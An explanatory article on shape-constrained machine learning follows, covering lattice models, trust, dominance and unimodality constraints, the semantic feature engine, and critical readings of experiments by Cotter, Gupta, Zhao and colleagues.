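The trapezoid conditions still allow a weighted average, but not with the two φ outputs described earlier. One of those outputs is the weight itself, which rises even for the worst rating. For a rating r between 0 and 1 with positive weight w, φ can instead output r·w, which measures praise, and −(1 − r)·w, which measures criticism as a negative number. Both satisfy the trapezoid constraint. If their averages are P and −Q, the weighted average is P/(P + Q), which rises with P and falls with Q, as it should.

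### The semantic feature engine

Cotter and colleagues also wanted to use set functions on text and other inputs that a model may never have seen in the same combination. The usual approach gives each word or phrase an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and feeds these into a neural network. The individual numbers have no inherent meaning, and retraining the model may change them radically. The researchers propose the semantic feature engine, which instead gives each phrase an estimate of the label itself.

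Their example is predicting how much someone will enjoy "green tea cake":

1. The engine splits the text into all its phrases: "green tea cake", "green tea", "tea cake", "green", "tea" and "cake".
2. It looks up each phrase in a table of estimated enjoyment. The table has no entry for "green tea cake" or "tea cake", but it has one for each of the others.
3. It drops "green" and "tea", because the estimate for "green tea" is more specific and the single words could mislead.
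4. It attaches other features to the two remaining phrases, such as the number of words and the confidence in each estimate.
5. A learned set function combines "green tea" and "cake" into one prediction.

The set function must be increasing in each phrase's estimate. A trapezoid constraint can also make it rely more on an estimate when the phrase is longer or the confidence is higher.

Each table entry is the average label of the training examples that contain the phrase. The averages follow the same rule about longer phrases, so an example that contains "green tea" doesn't count towards the entry for "green" if "green tea" has its own entry. The engine leaves out phrases with too few examples. Cotter and colleagues recommend training the set function on separate data to reduce overfitting.

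The 2018 version of the work shows the intermediate steps for a French recipe when the model has to judge whether it is Mexican. With 20 possible cuisines, an estimate of 5% is neutral. The table contains three relevant groups of ingredients:

| Ingredients | Recipes in the table | Share that are Mexican | Output of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt, water, fennel bulb | 17 | 5.9% | −0.005 |
| Salt, water, sugar | 510 | 4.3% | −0.156 |
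| Grapefruit juice | 10 | 20% | 0.075 |

The grapefruit estimate is the furthest from neutral, but it comes from only ten recipes and a single ingredient. Salt, water and sugar have about twice as much effect. The three outputs average about −0.03, which ρ converts to a final score of −0.28, so the model correctly classifies the recipe as not Mexican. Cotter and colleagues had imposed only monotonicity at that stage, so the model learned from data to rely more on the larger group. A trapezoid constraint would guarantee a form of that behaviour for every recipe.

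Such a prediction is easy to trace to its causes when K = 1, because each group has a single score. With larger K, ρ can combine several scores per group nonlinearly, which makes one group's contribution harder to isolate.

### Four comparisons with neural networks

Cotter and colleagues tested their set functions on four problems. The lattice models were always monotonic in one or two inputs, and some also had trapezoid constraints. For puzzle sales, "simple averaging" means a linear regression on each puzzle's average review features. For Kickstarter and recipes, it means averaging the engine's estimates.

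| Problem and test measure | Test examples | Ordinary network | Simple averaging | Deep sets | Monotonic lattices | With trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle sales, MSE | 199 | – | 8,221 | 8,323 | 8,330 | 7,587 |
| Kickstarter success, accuracy | 66,208 | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.7% | 65.8% | 65.8–65.9% |
| Recipe cuisine, correct answer in top three | 7,946 | 88.9% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 88.8% | 88.0–88.3% |
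| User intent, accuracy | 157,627 | – | – | 64.82% | 64.93% | 65.01% |

The puzzle task is the sales forecast from the paper on diminishing returns, but the set functions use each review's star rating and word count instead of the averages. The trapezoid constraint makes longer reviews count for more, and it appears to reduce the error by 9%. But with 199 test puzzles, one forecast off by about 385 sales would account for the whole difference.

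The 2018 version gives another reason for doubt, because one of its lattice models without trapezoid constraints had a lower error than the 2019 model with the constraint. Those 2018 models had errors of 7,502 and 7,737, while the errors for linear regression and deep sets are the same in both versions. The 2018 table labels its figures as mean absolute error, but they must be squared errors. A March 2026 run of TensorFlow's tutorial *TF Lattice Aggregate Function Models*, which uses the same puzzle data, had a mean absolute error of only 46.

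That tutorial also shows how constraints can interact. It imposes a trapezoid constraint, so that the star rating counts for more when more people found the review helpful, and a monotonicity constraint, so that predicted sales never fall as helpful votes increase. At the lowest star rating, the trapezoid constraint prevents predicted sales from rising with helpful votes and the monotonicity constraint prevents them from falling, so helpful votes can't affect the prediction.

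The plain neural network in the 2018 paper on diminishing returns had a puzzle error of 5,652, about a quarter below the best result in the table. The comparison is close but not exact, because the later experiment had one fewer puzzle in each part of the data, and the earlier figure came from a single training run of a type of model whose results can vary a lot. The linear models in the two papers had similar errors, 8,189 to 8,270 in 2018 and 8,221 in 2019, so the test sets were probably about equally hard. These results give no evidence that using individual reviews improved the forecasts.

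The Kickstarter models predict from a campaign's title whether it will succeed. The table of estimates alone is informative, since 73% of the 871 titles with "a short film" succeeded, compared with 10% of the 773 titles with "app". The engine with a learned set function was about one percentage point more accurate than the ordinary network, even though the network trained on all the data at once. Most of that gain doesn't depend on shape constraints, because deep sets were nearly as accurate with the same estimates. The remaining difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points is too small to mean much on a test set of this size.

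On recipes, trapezoid constraints lowered top-three accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, or about 40 to 60 recipes. Cotter and colleagues suspect, but don't test, that some test recipes closely resembled training recipes and so rewarded memorization. This would also explain the ordinary network's good result. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on details of the set-up. In the 2018 version, which used slightly different features, the network scored lowest of the three main methods, with 88.3%, compared with 88.8% for deep sets and 89.0% for the best lattice model.

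For user intent, the models predict whether someone searching Google wants a place or a webpage. For example, "coffee" suggests a place, while "is coffee carcinogenic" suggests a webpage. The search engine's table held more than a billion phrases and estimates based on over 100 billion examples. The researchers then trained and tested the set functions on relatively difficult queries, which may be why accuracy is about 65%. The trapezoid model was 0.19 points more accurate than deep sets, a difference of about 300 queries, but the trapezoid constraints accounted for less than half of that gain.

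Cotter and colleagues claim only similar accuracy to neural networks, which is fair. As in the paper on diminishing returns, the reasons to use the constraints are guaranteed behaviour and easier debugging.

### Trust in the restaurant tutorial

The main TensorFlow Lattice tutorial also uses a restaurant example, but its models don't take sets as inputs. The tutorial simulates clicks on search results and trains models to predict them from a restaurant's average rating, number of reviews and price category. The 162 training examples mostly involve good, popular restaurants, as they might if users saw only the top results. The test data covers restaurants more evenly, so the test is non-IID.

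The measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. In the run of March 2026, gradient-boosted trees had a test AUC of 0.836 and a neural network 0.818. The five lattice models, TFL0 to TFL4, are all monotonic in rating and number of reviews:

| Model | Additional constraints | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TFL0 | None | 0.798 |
| TFL1 | Price order, concavity in reviews | 0.850 |
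| TFL2 | Price order, trust | 0.846 |
| TFL3 | Price order, trust, concavity in reviews | 0.858 |
| TFL4 | Same as TFL3, with smoother calibrators | 0.859 |

The price-order constraint keeps a restaurant in the second-cheapest category from scoring below an otherwise identical one in the cheapest. The trust constraint makes the score depend more on the rating when there are more reviews.

Monotonicity alone did worse than the trees, and the full set of constraints did better. The tutorial presents the models as a series of steps, but some steps change more than one setting. TFL1 adds concavity as well as the price order, though the text mentions only the price order, and TFL2 adds trust but removes concavity. Only comparing TFL1 with TFL3 isolates trust, which raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.858, and only comparing TFL2 with TFL3 isolates concavity, which raised it from 0.846 to 0.858. Both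 gains come from one run on one small synthetic dataset, so either could be due to chance. On the validation data, which has the same bias towards popular restaurants as the training data, adding concavity lowered the AUC from 0.775 to 0.751.

The model uses an Edgeworth trust constraint, which suits the problem better than a trapezoid constraint because more reviews also indicate popularity. The constraint applies to the lattice, but the model then passes the lattice's output through another calibrator and a logistic function that converts it to a probability, and either step can break the constraint. Narayan and Zhao recommend caution with constraints on several inputs in deep models because it is hard to work out how the constraints combine from end to end.

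In this case, the Edgeworth constraint would be wrong for the click probability. The simulation's formula satisfies the constraint before the logistic function is applied but not after. For a restaurant in the cheapest category with 20 reviews, raising the rating from four stars to five increases the true click rate from 51% to 69%. With 200 reviews, the same change increases it only from 91% to 97%, because the rate is already close to its maximum.

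## Dominance, complements and unimodality between inputs

A trust constraint governs how two inputs act together. In their 2020 paper, Gupta and colleagues looked for other constraints on several inputs that would be useful in practice, and judged many candidates by a few criteria. A data scientist should be able to apply the constraint correctly, and an end user should be able to understand it. It shouldn't be too sensitive to changes in an input's units, although some sensitivity can capture extra knowledge. It should still hold through the layers of a deep model under reasonable conditions. It should also be expressible as linear inequalities on the parameters, so that a program can check it in a trained model and enforce it during training.

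Gupta and her coauthors kept four categories of constraints: dominance, complements, diminishers and unimodality. All four work for calibrated lattices and simpler models. The paper leaves open whether neural networks and decision trees could satisfy them too.

### Dominance

A dominance constraint requires one input to matter more to the output than another. For example, last week's sales should usually affect a forecast more than sales from two months ago. Narayan and Zhao point out that exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting technique, already behaves this way.

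Monotonic dominance of input a over input b compares slopes:

∂f/∂a ≥ ∂f/∂b ≥ 0 at every point.

Range dominance compares full swings. The function must be increasing in both inputs, and moving a from its minimum to its maximum must change the output at least as much as moving b does:

f(a_max, b) − f(a_min, b) ≥ f(a, b_max) − f(a, b_min) for every a and b.

If both inputs run from 0 to 1, the function 5a + 3b satisfies both constraints, because the slope and swing are both 5 for a and both 3 for b. The function 5a² + 3b has the same swings, so it satisfies range dominance. But its slope in a is 10a, which is less than 3 when a is below 0.3, so it violates monotonic dominance. If b runs from 0 to 10 instead, the slopes of 5a + 3b don't change, but the swing of b grows to 30, which violates range dominance.

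Monotonic dominance therefore depends on units, while range dominance depends on the limits of each input. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its slope by 100 but does not change its swing. In the bar-exam data, one grade point is a much larger step than one LSAT point, so comparing their slopes directly makes little sense. Gupta and colleagues instead used a scaled version of monotonic dominance, which requires the slope in a to be at least a chosen constant C times the slope in b. A designer can enforce this by rescaling an input before passing it to the rest of the model.

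In a lattice with two grid points per input, both forms of dominance reduce to the same inequalities. Besides monotonicity, they require the average of the "both low" and "both high" entries to be no more than the entry where only the stronger input is high, and no less than the entry where only the weaker input is high. In the invented bar-exam table, "both low" is 0.2 and "both high" is 1.0, so the average is 0.6. A high LSAT score alone gives 0.6, the minimum allowed, and a high GPA alone gives 0.5, so the LSAT dominates.

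The two forms differ once the model has calibrators. Range dominance only requires the calibrators to be increasing and to use the full scale from 0 to 1. Monotonic dominance requires the flattest part of a's calibrator to be at least as steep as the steepest part of b's. If the inputs and outputs of both calibrators run from 0 to 1, each calibrator has an average slope of 1. Monotonic dominance can then hold only if every slope equals 1, so both calibrators must be straight lines that leave their inputs unchanged.

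Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, found a similar problem in additive models. If the stronger input's curve is flat at any point, the weaker input can't have any effect, because its slope everywhere must be at least zero and no greater than the stronger input's slope at that point, which is zero. This is a serious restriction because effects commonly taper off.

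Ignoring dominance can also do harm. Chen and Ye imagine an additive model that predicts a 30% chance of default for a borrower with one payment over 60 days late, 40% for two such payments, 20% for one payment 30 to 59 days late and 0% for no late payments. The model then predicts 50% for a borrower with one payment of each kind. That borrower could lower the prediction to 40%, and get a better credit score, by leaving the newer debt unpaid for another month.

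Chen and Ye keep most of the model additive but feed inputs that need monotonic dominance into a shared neural network and penalize violations. This only partly answers the question about neural networks, because a penalty doesn't guarantee the constraint. They also define a weaker version that compares the slopes only where the two inputs have equal values. It suits counts of recent and older late payments, because a first older one might reasonably matter more than a tenth recent one. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) and *Explaining Risks* (2025) also apply the idea to credit scoring. Both are about attribution, or dividing responsibility for a prediction among its inputs.

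One advantage of monotonic dominance is that it still holds after any increasing function is applied to the output. Such a function multiplies both slopes at a point by the same number, so it can't reverse their order. Range dominance is only guaranteed to hold if the function is a straight line. If a later layer capped the bar-exam scores at 0.6, the LSAT could move a high-GPA student's score only from 0.5 to 0.6, while GPA could still move a low-LSAT student's score from 0.2 to 0.5.

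TensorFlow warns in the library's documentation that a model may not strictly satisfy either dominance constraint at the end of training, and recommends more projection steps if so. Anyone who needs the guarantee should therefore check the final table.

### Complements and diminishers

The Edgeworth constraint, which expresses the economic idea of complements, is symmetric: if b raises the effect of a, then a raises the effect of b. Neither input has to be good in itself. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, bug spray is more useful on a holiday with more mosquitoes, although neither mosquitoes nor carrying spray makes a holiday more fun. The trapezoid constraint isn't symmetric, because it treats one input as a measurement and the other as a reason to trust it.

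The 2020 paper adds joint monotonicity, which requires the output not to fall when both inputs rise by the same amount:

∂f/∂a + ∂f/∂b ≥ 0 at every point.

Suppose a hotel with a beds and b guests makes a profit of 5ab − 2a + 9b. Adding a bed to an empty hotel lowers profit by 2, so profit isn't monotonic in beds. Adding a bed and a guest together always raises profit, because the two slopes add up to 5a + 5b + 7, which is always positive. This is a mild example, since one guest is enough to make every extra bed profitable.

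Joint monotonicity often requires scaling the inputs. For example, adding bedrooms to a house without adding floor area may lower its price because the rooms get too small, but a house that gains a bedroom and enough space for it should be worth more. The designer has to choose how many square metres are enough. Joint monotonicity also requires the calibrators to be straight lines with the same slope, so that equal steps in the raw inputs are equal steps in the lattice.

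A diminisher, the opposite of a complement, makes another input matter less. Subscribing to Netflix will probably add less viewing time for someone who already subscribes to HBO than for someone who has neither. The inputs don't have to be substitutes. For example, when ranking coffee shops, people care less about a shop's star rating if the shop is far away.

Gupta and colleagues model diminishers by reversing the trust constraints. Reverse Edgeworth requires the effect of a to shrink or stay the same as b rises. Reverse trapezoid requires the interval of reachable outputs to narrow or stay the same at both ends. Reverse Edgeworth is the better choice for the coffee shops, because reverse trapezoid would prevent a one-star shop from scoring lower when it is farther away, which is not what most people looking for coffee want.

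### Unimodality

A function is unimodal if it has one lowest point and never falls along any straight line away from that point. A designer can reverse the definition for a function with one highest point, such as the chance of scoring from different free-kick positions. Every convex function with a lowest point is unimodal, but a unimodal function can also flatten out, or curve upward in some places and downward in others.

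A designer can easily force a curve to fall before a given point and rise after it, but usually doesn't know where the lowest point should be. Earlier methods either required this point as an input or had to try every candidate. *Shape-Constrained Distributional Optimization via Importance-Weighted Sample Average Approximation* (2024), which optimises over probability distributions, still requires the user to specify the peak.

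Gupta and colleagues solved this with two layers. The first is an increasing calibrator, and the second is a piecewise linear function with an odd number of knots, whose lowest point is always the middle knot. The calibrator can map any chosen input value to that knot, so training moves the lowest point by changing the calibrator's values. In their illustration, the second layer has its minimum at 1, and the calibrator outputs 1 when the input is about 7.8, so the whole function is lowest there.

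With several inputs, the second layer is a lattice with an odd number of grid points in each direction and its minimum at the centre. The 2020 paper requires that the table values not decrease along any edge leading away from the centre. This is sufficient for unimodality but not necessary. Zhao, Louidor and Gupta (2022), in *Global Optimization Networks*, called the condition "overly restrictive" and found one that is both necessary and sufficient.

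For example, suppose the centre has a value of 0, the grid point to its right 0.2, the one above it 0.8 and the corner between them 0.6. The 2020 condition rules this out because the value falls from 0.8 to 0.6 from left to right along the top edge. But the value still rises along every straight line from the centre. The exact condition only requires the corner to be at least the average of its two neighbours, which is 0.5.

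The stricter condition, however, has the advantage of making the whole two-layer model unimodal. It requires the output to rise whenever any input moves away from its best value, and stretching the inputs can't change that. The exact condition concerns straight lines in the calibrated inputs, which uneven stretching can turn into curves in the raw inputs, so the whole model may fail the straight-line definition of unimodality. It still has a known lowest point.

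Zhao and colleagues need only a known lowest or highest point. They want to find the best input, such as the right dose of a medicine, from a fixed set of noisy examples and with only one guess. They fit a flipped version of the two-layer model, without assuming that the true function is unimodal, and find the model's peak by working out which input value each calibrator maps to the centre. This takes one calculation per input, whereas an ordinary neural network may have many peaks and no quick way to find the highest. Three grid points per input make the table larger than usual, with at least 59,049 entries for ten inputs, so they use ensembles of small lattices for larger problems.

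In one test, the models used 36 jigsaw puzzles released in 2017 to predict which of 27 released in 2019 would sell best. The new model picked the actual best seller. An ordinary neural network and a convex one came close, but both predicted that the ideal puzzle would have no pieces. In another test, the new model chose a $375 wine that critics had rated 97 out of 100, while the neural network chose the most expensive bottle, which cost $3,300 and was rated 88. These are single guesses, so they show little about reliability.

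In a more informative experiment, repeated 50 times on each of five datasets, Zhao and colleagues gave each method the results of 25 random settings for an image classifier and used it to look for a better one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the classifiers averaged 70.9% accuracy (±0.4) with the new model, 67.8% (±1.0) with a neural network and 67.7% (±1.6) with a convex network. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, all the methods reached about 99%. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to help less when a function has many separate low points and no overall trend.

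Unimodality can also apply to outputs. In *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025), the labels are ordered, as with ratings from one to five, and the predicted probabilities should rise to a peak and then fall across the labels. The inputs don't need an order, so this works for images, where a constraint on individual pixels would make little sense.

### The experiments

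Gupta and colleagues tested the constraints on four problems. The margins of error are 95% intervals, but what they cover varies.

In the weekly sales experiment, the models predicted next week's sales of 811 products from the previous two to ten weeks. Without constraints, adding more weeks lowered the training error but raised the test error, a clear sign of overfitting. Monotonicity reduced the overfitting, and requiring recent weeks to dominate older ones reduced it further. The result held over 100 random splits of the products. It is the paper's most convincing case for dominance because the constraint was obvious in advance. It also shows that constraints can help when there are few examples, even without a shift in the data.

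The Mount Rainier models predicted the share of climbers who reached the summit on each of 464 days, using the weather, the month and a battery voltage. Over 100 random splits, a calibrated lattice had a test MSE of 0.030 (±0.0019). Making it unimodal in humidity and month lowered this to 0.027 (±0.0018). The intervals overlap slightly, and the researchers chose the constraint after looking at the data, apparently including the days later used for testing. They also gave days without climbers, mostly in winter, a success rate of zero. This builds a summer peak into the labels, so the test partly measures whether the model can learn when people climb.

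The experiments on the other two problems compare several constraints. The Play Store models predict the logarithm of an app's install count, and the user-intent models classify Google searches. All figures are test MSE, and every row after "Monotonicity" also includes that constraint.

| Constraints | Play Store, shifted test | Play Store, IID test | User intent, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
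| None | 1.279 ± 0.0028 | 1.234 ± 0.0112 | – |
| Monotonicity | 1.276 ± 0.0028 | 1.236 ± 0.0119 | 0.752 ± 0.0002 |
| Edgeworth | 1.279 ± 0.0032 | 1.229 ± 0.0091 | 0.751 ± 0.0001 |
| Range dominance | 1.250 ± 0.0020 | 1.237 ± 0.0097 | 0.751 ± 0.0002 |
| Edgeworth and range dominance | 1.252 ± 0.0020 | 1.246 ± 0.0093 | 0.750 ± 0.0002 |
| Trapezoid | – | – | 0.764 ± 0.0002 |
| Trapezoid and range dominance | – | – | 0.766 ± 0.0001 |

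In the shifted Play Store test, the models trained on family apps, which were 18% of the data, and predicted installs for all other categories. Range dominance lowered the error by about 2%. In the IID test, which used random splits and added the app's category as an input, no constraint made a detectable difference. This fits the claim that constraints help most when the test data differs from the training data, but the evidence is weaker than the error margins suggest because, in the shifted test, they cover only the variation across 100 retrainings on one split, not the choice of apps.

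Gupta and colleagues also tried dominance on different pairs of inputs and reported the best ones, which were the number of reviews over price and price over average rating. Few people would have insisted beforehand that price matters more than rating. If "best" meant the lowest test error, some of the gain comes from the selection itself. Adding dominance to the monotonic model also lowered its training error from 1.198 to 1.189. A constraint can't improve the best possible fit, so the monotonic model probably hadn't reached its own, and dominance may have helped partly by making training easier.

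The user intent experiment is a fairer test because the researchers chose the constraints in advance from their knowledge of the problem. The models were trained on 300,000 American searches and predicted the intent of 350,000 from other countries. Of the 19 inputs, 11 were monotonic. Four pairs had range dominance, 11 pairs were complements and three were diminishers. Edgeworth and range dominance constraints together lowered the error by about 0.3%, while trapezoid constraints raised it by 1.6%. The comparison didn't include an unconstrained model, so it can't show whether monotonicity itself helped.

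The constraints on pairs of inputs made training take 10–20% longer. That is a modest increase in return for a guarantee, though perhaps not for a 0.3% gain in accuracy alone.

### Why Edgeworth and range dominance proved more useful

Gupta and colleagues liked the simplicity of monotonic dominance and joint monotonicity but found them hard to use, because both restrict the calibrators too much. They didn't try either constraint on the user intent problem, because they knew that linear calibrators would make the model too inflexible for so much data. Range dominance and Edgeworth constraints allow nonlinear calibrators.

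They think trapezoid did worse than Edgeworth for the same reason, because it restricts the calibrators more. Another likely cause is that a trapezoid constraint doesn't let the output rise with the trust input when the measurement is at its lowest. An ensemble makes this worse, because a small lattice that contains the trust input but not the measurement can satisfy a trapezoid constraint only if its output doesn't depend on the trust input, whereas it satisfies an Edgeworth constraint automatically. The trapezoid model also had a higher training error than the Edgeworth model (0.686 versus 0.670), which suggests it was too rigid to fit even its training data.

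The trapezoid constraint still makes sense for the deeper set functions of 2019, whose later layers can break an Edgeworth constraint. An ensemble only adds up its lattices, which preserves both Edgeworth and range dominance constraints. Although the user intent task was classification, the researchers trained with squared error to get stable scores. This also avoids the need for a final logistic function, which could have broken either constraint.
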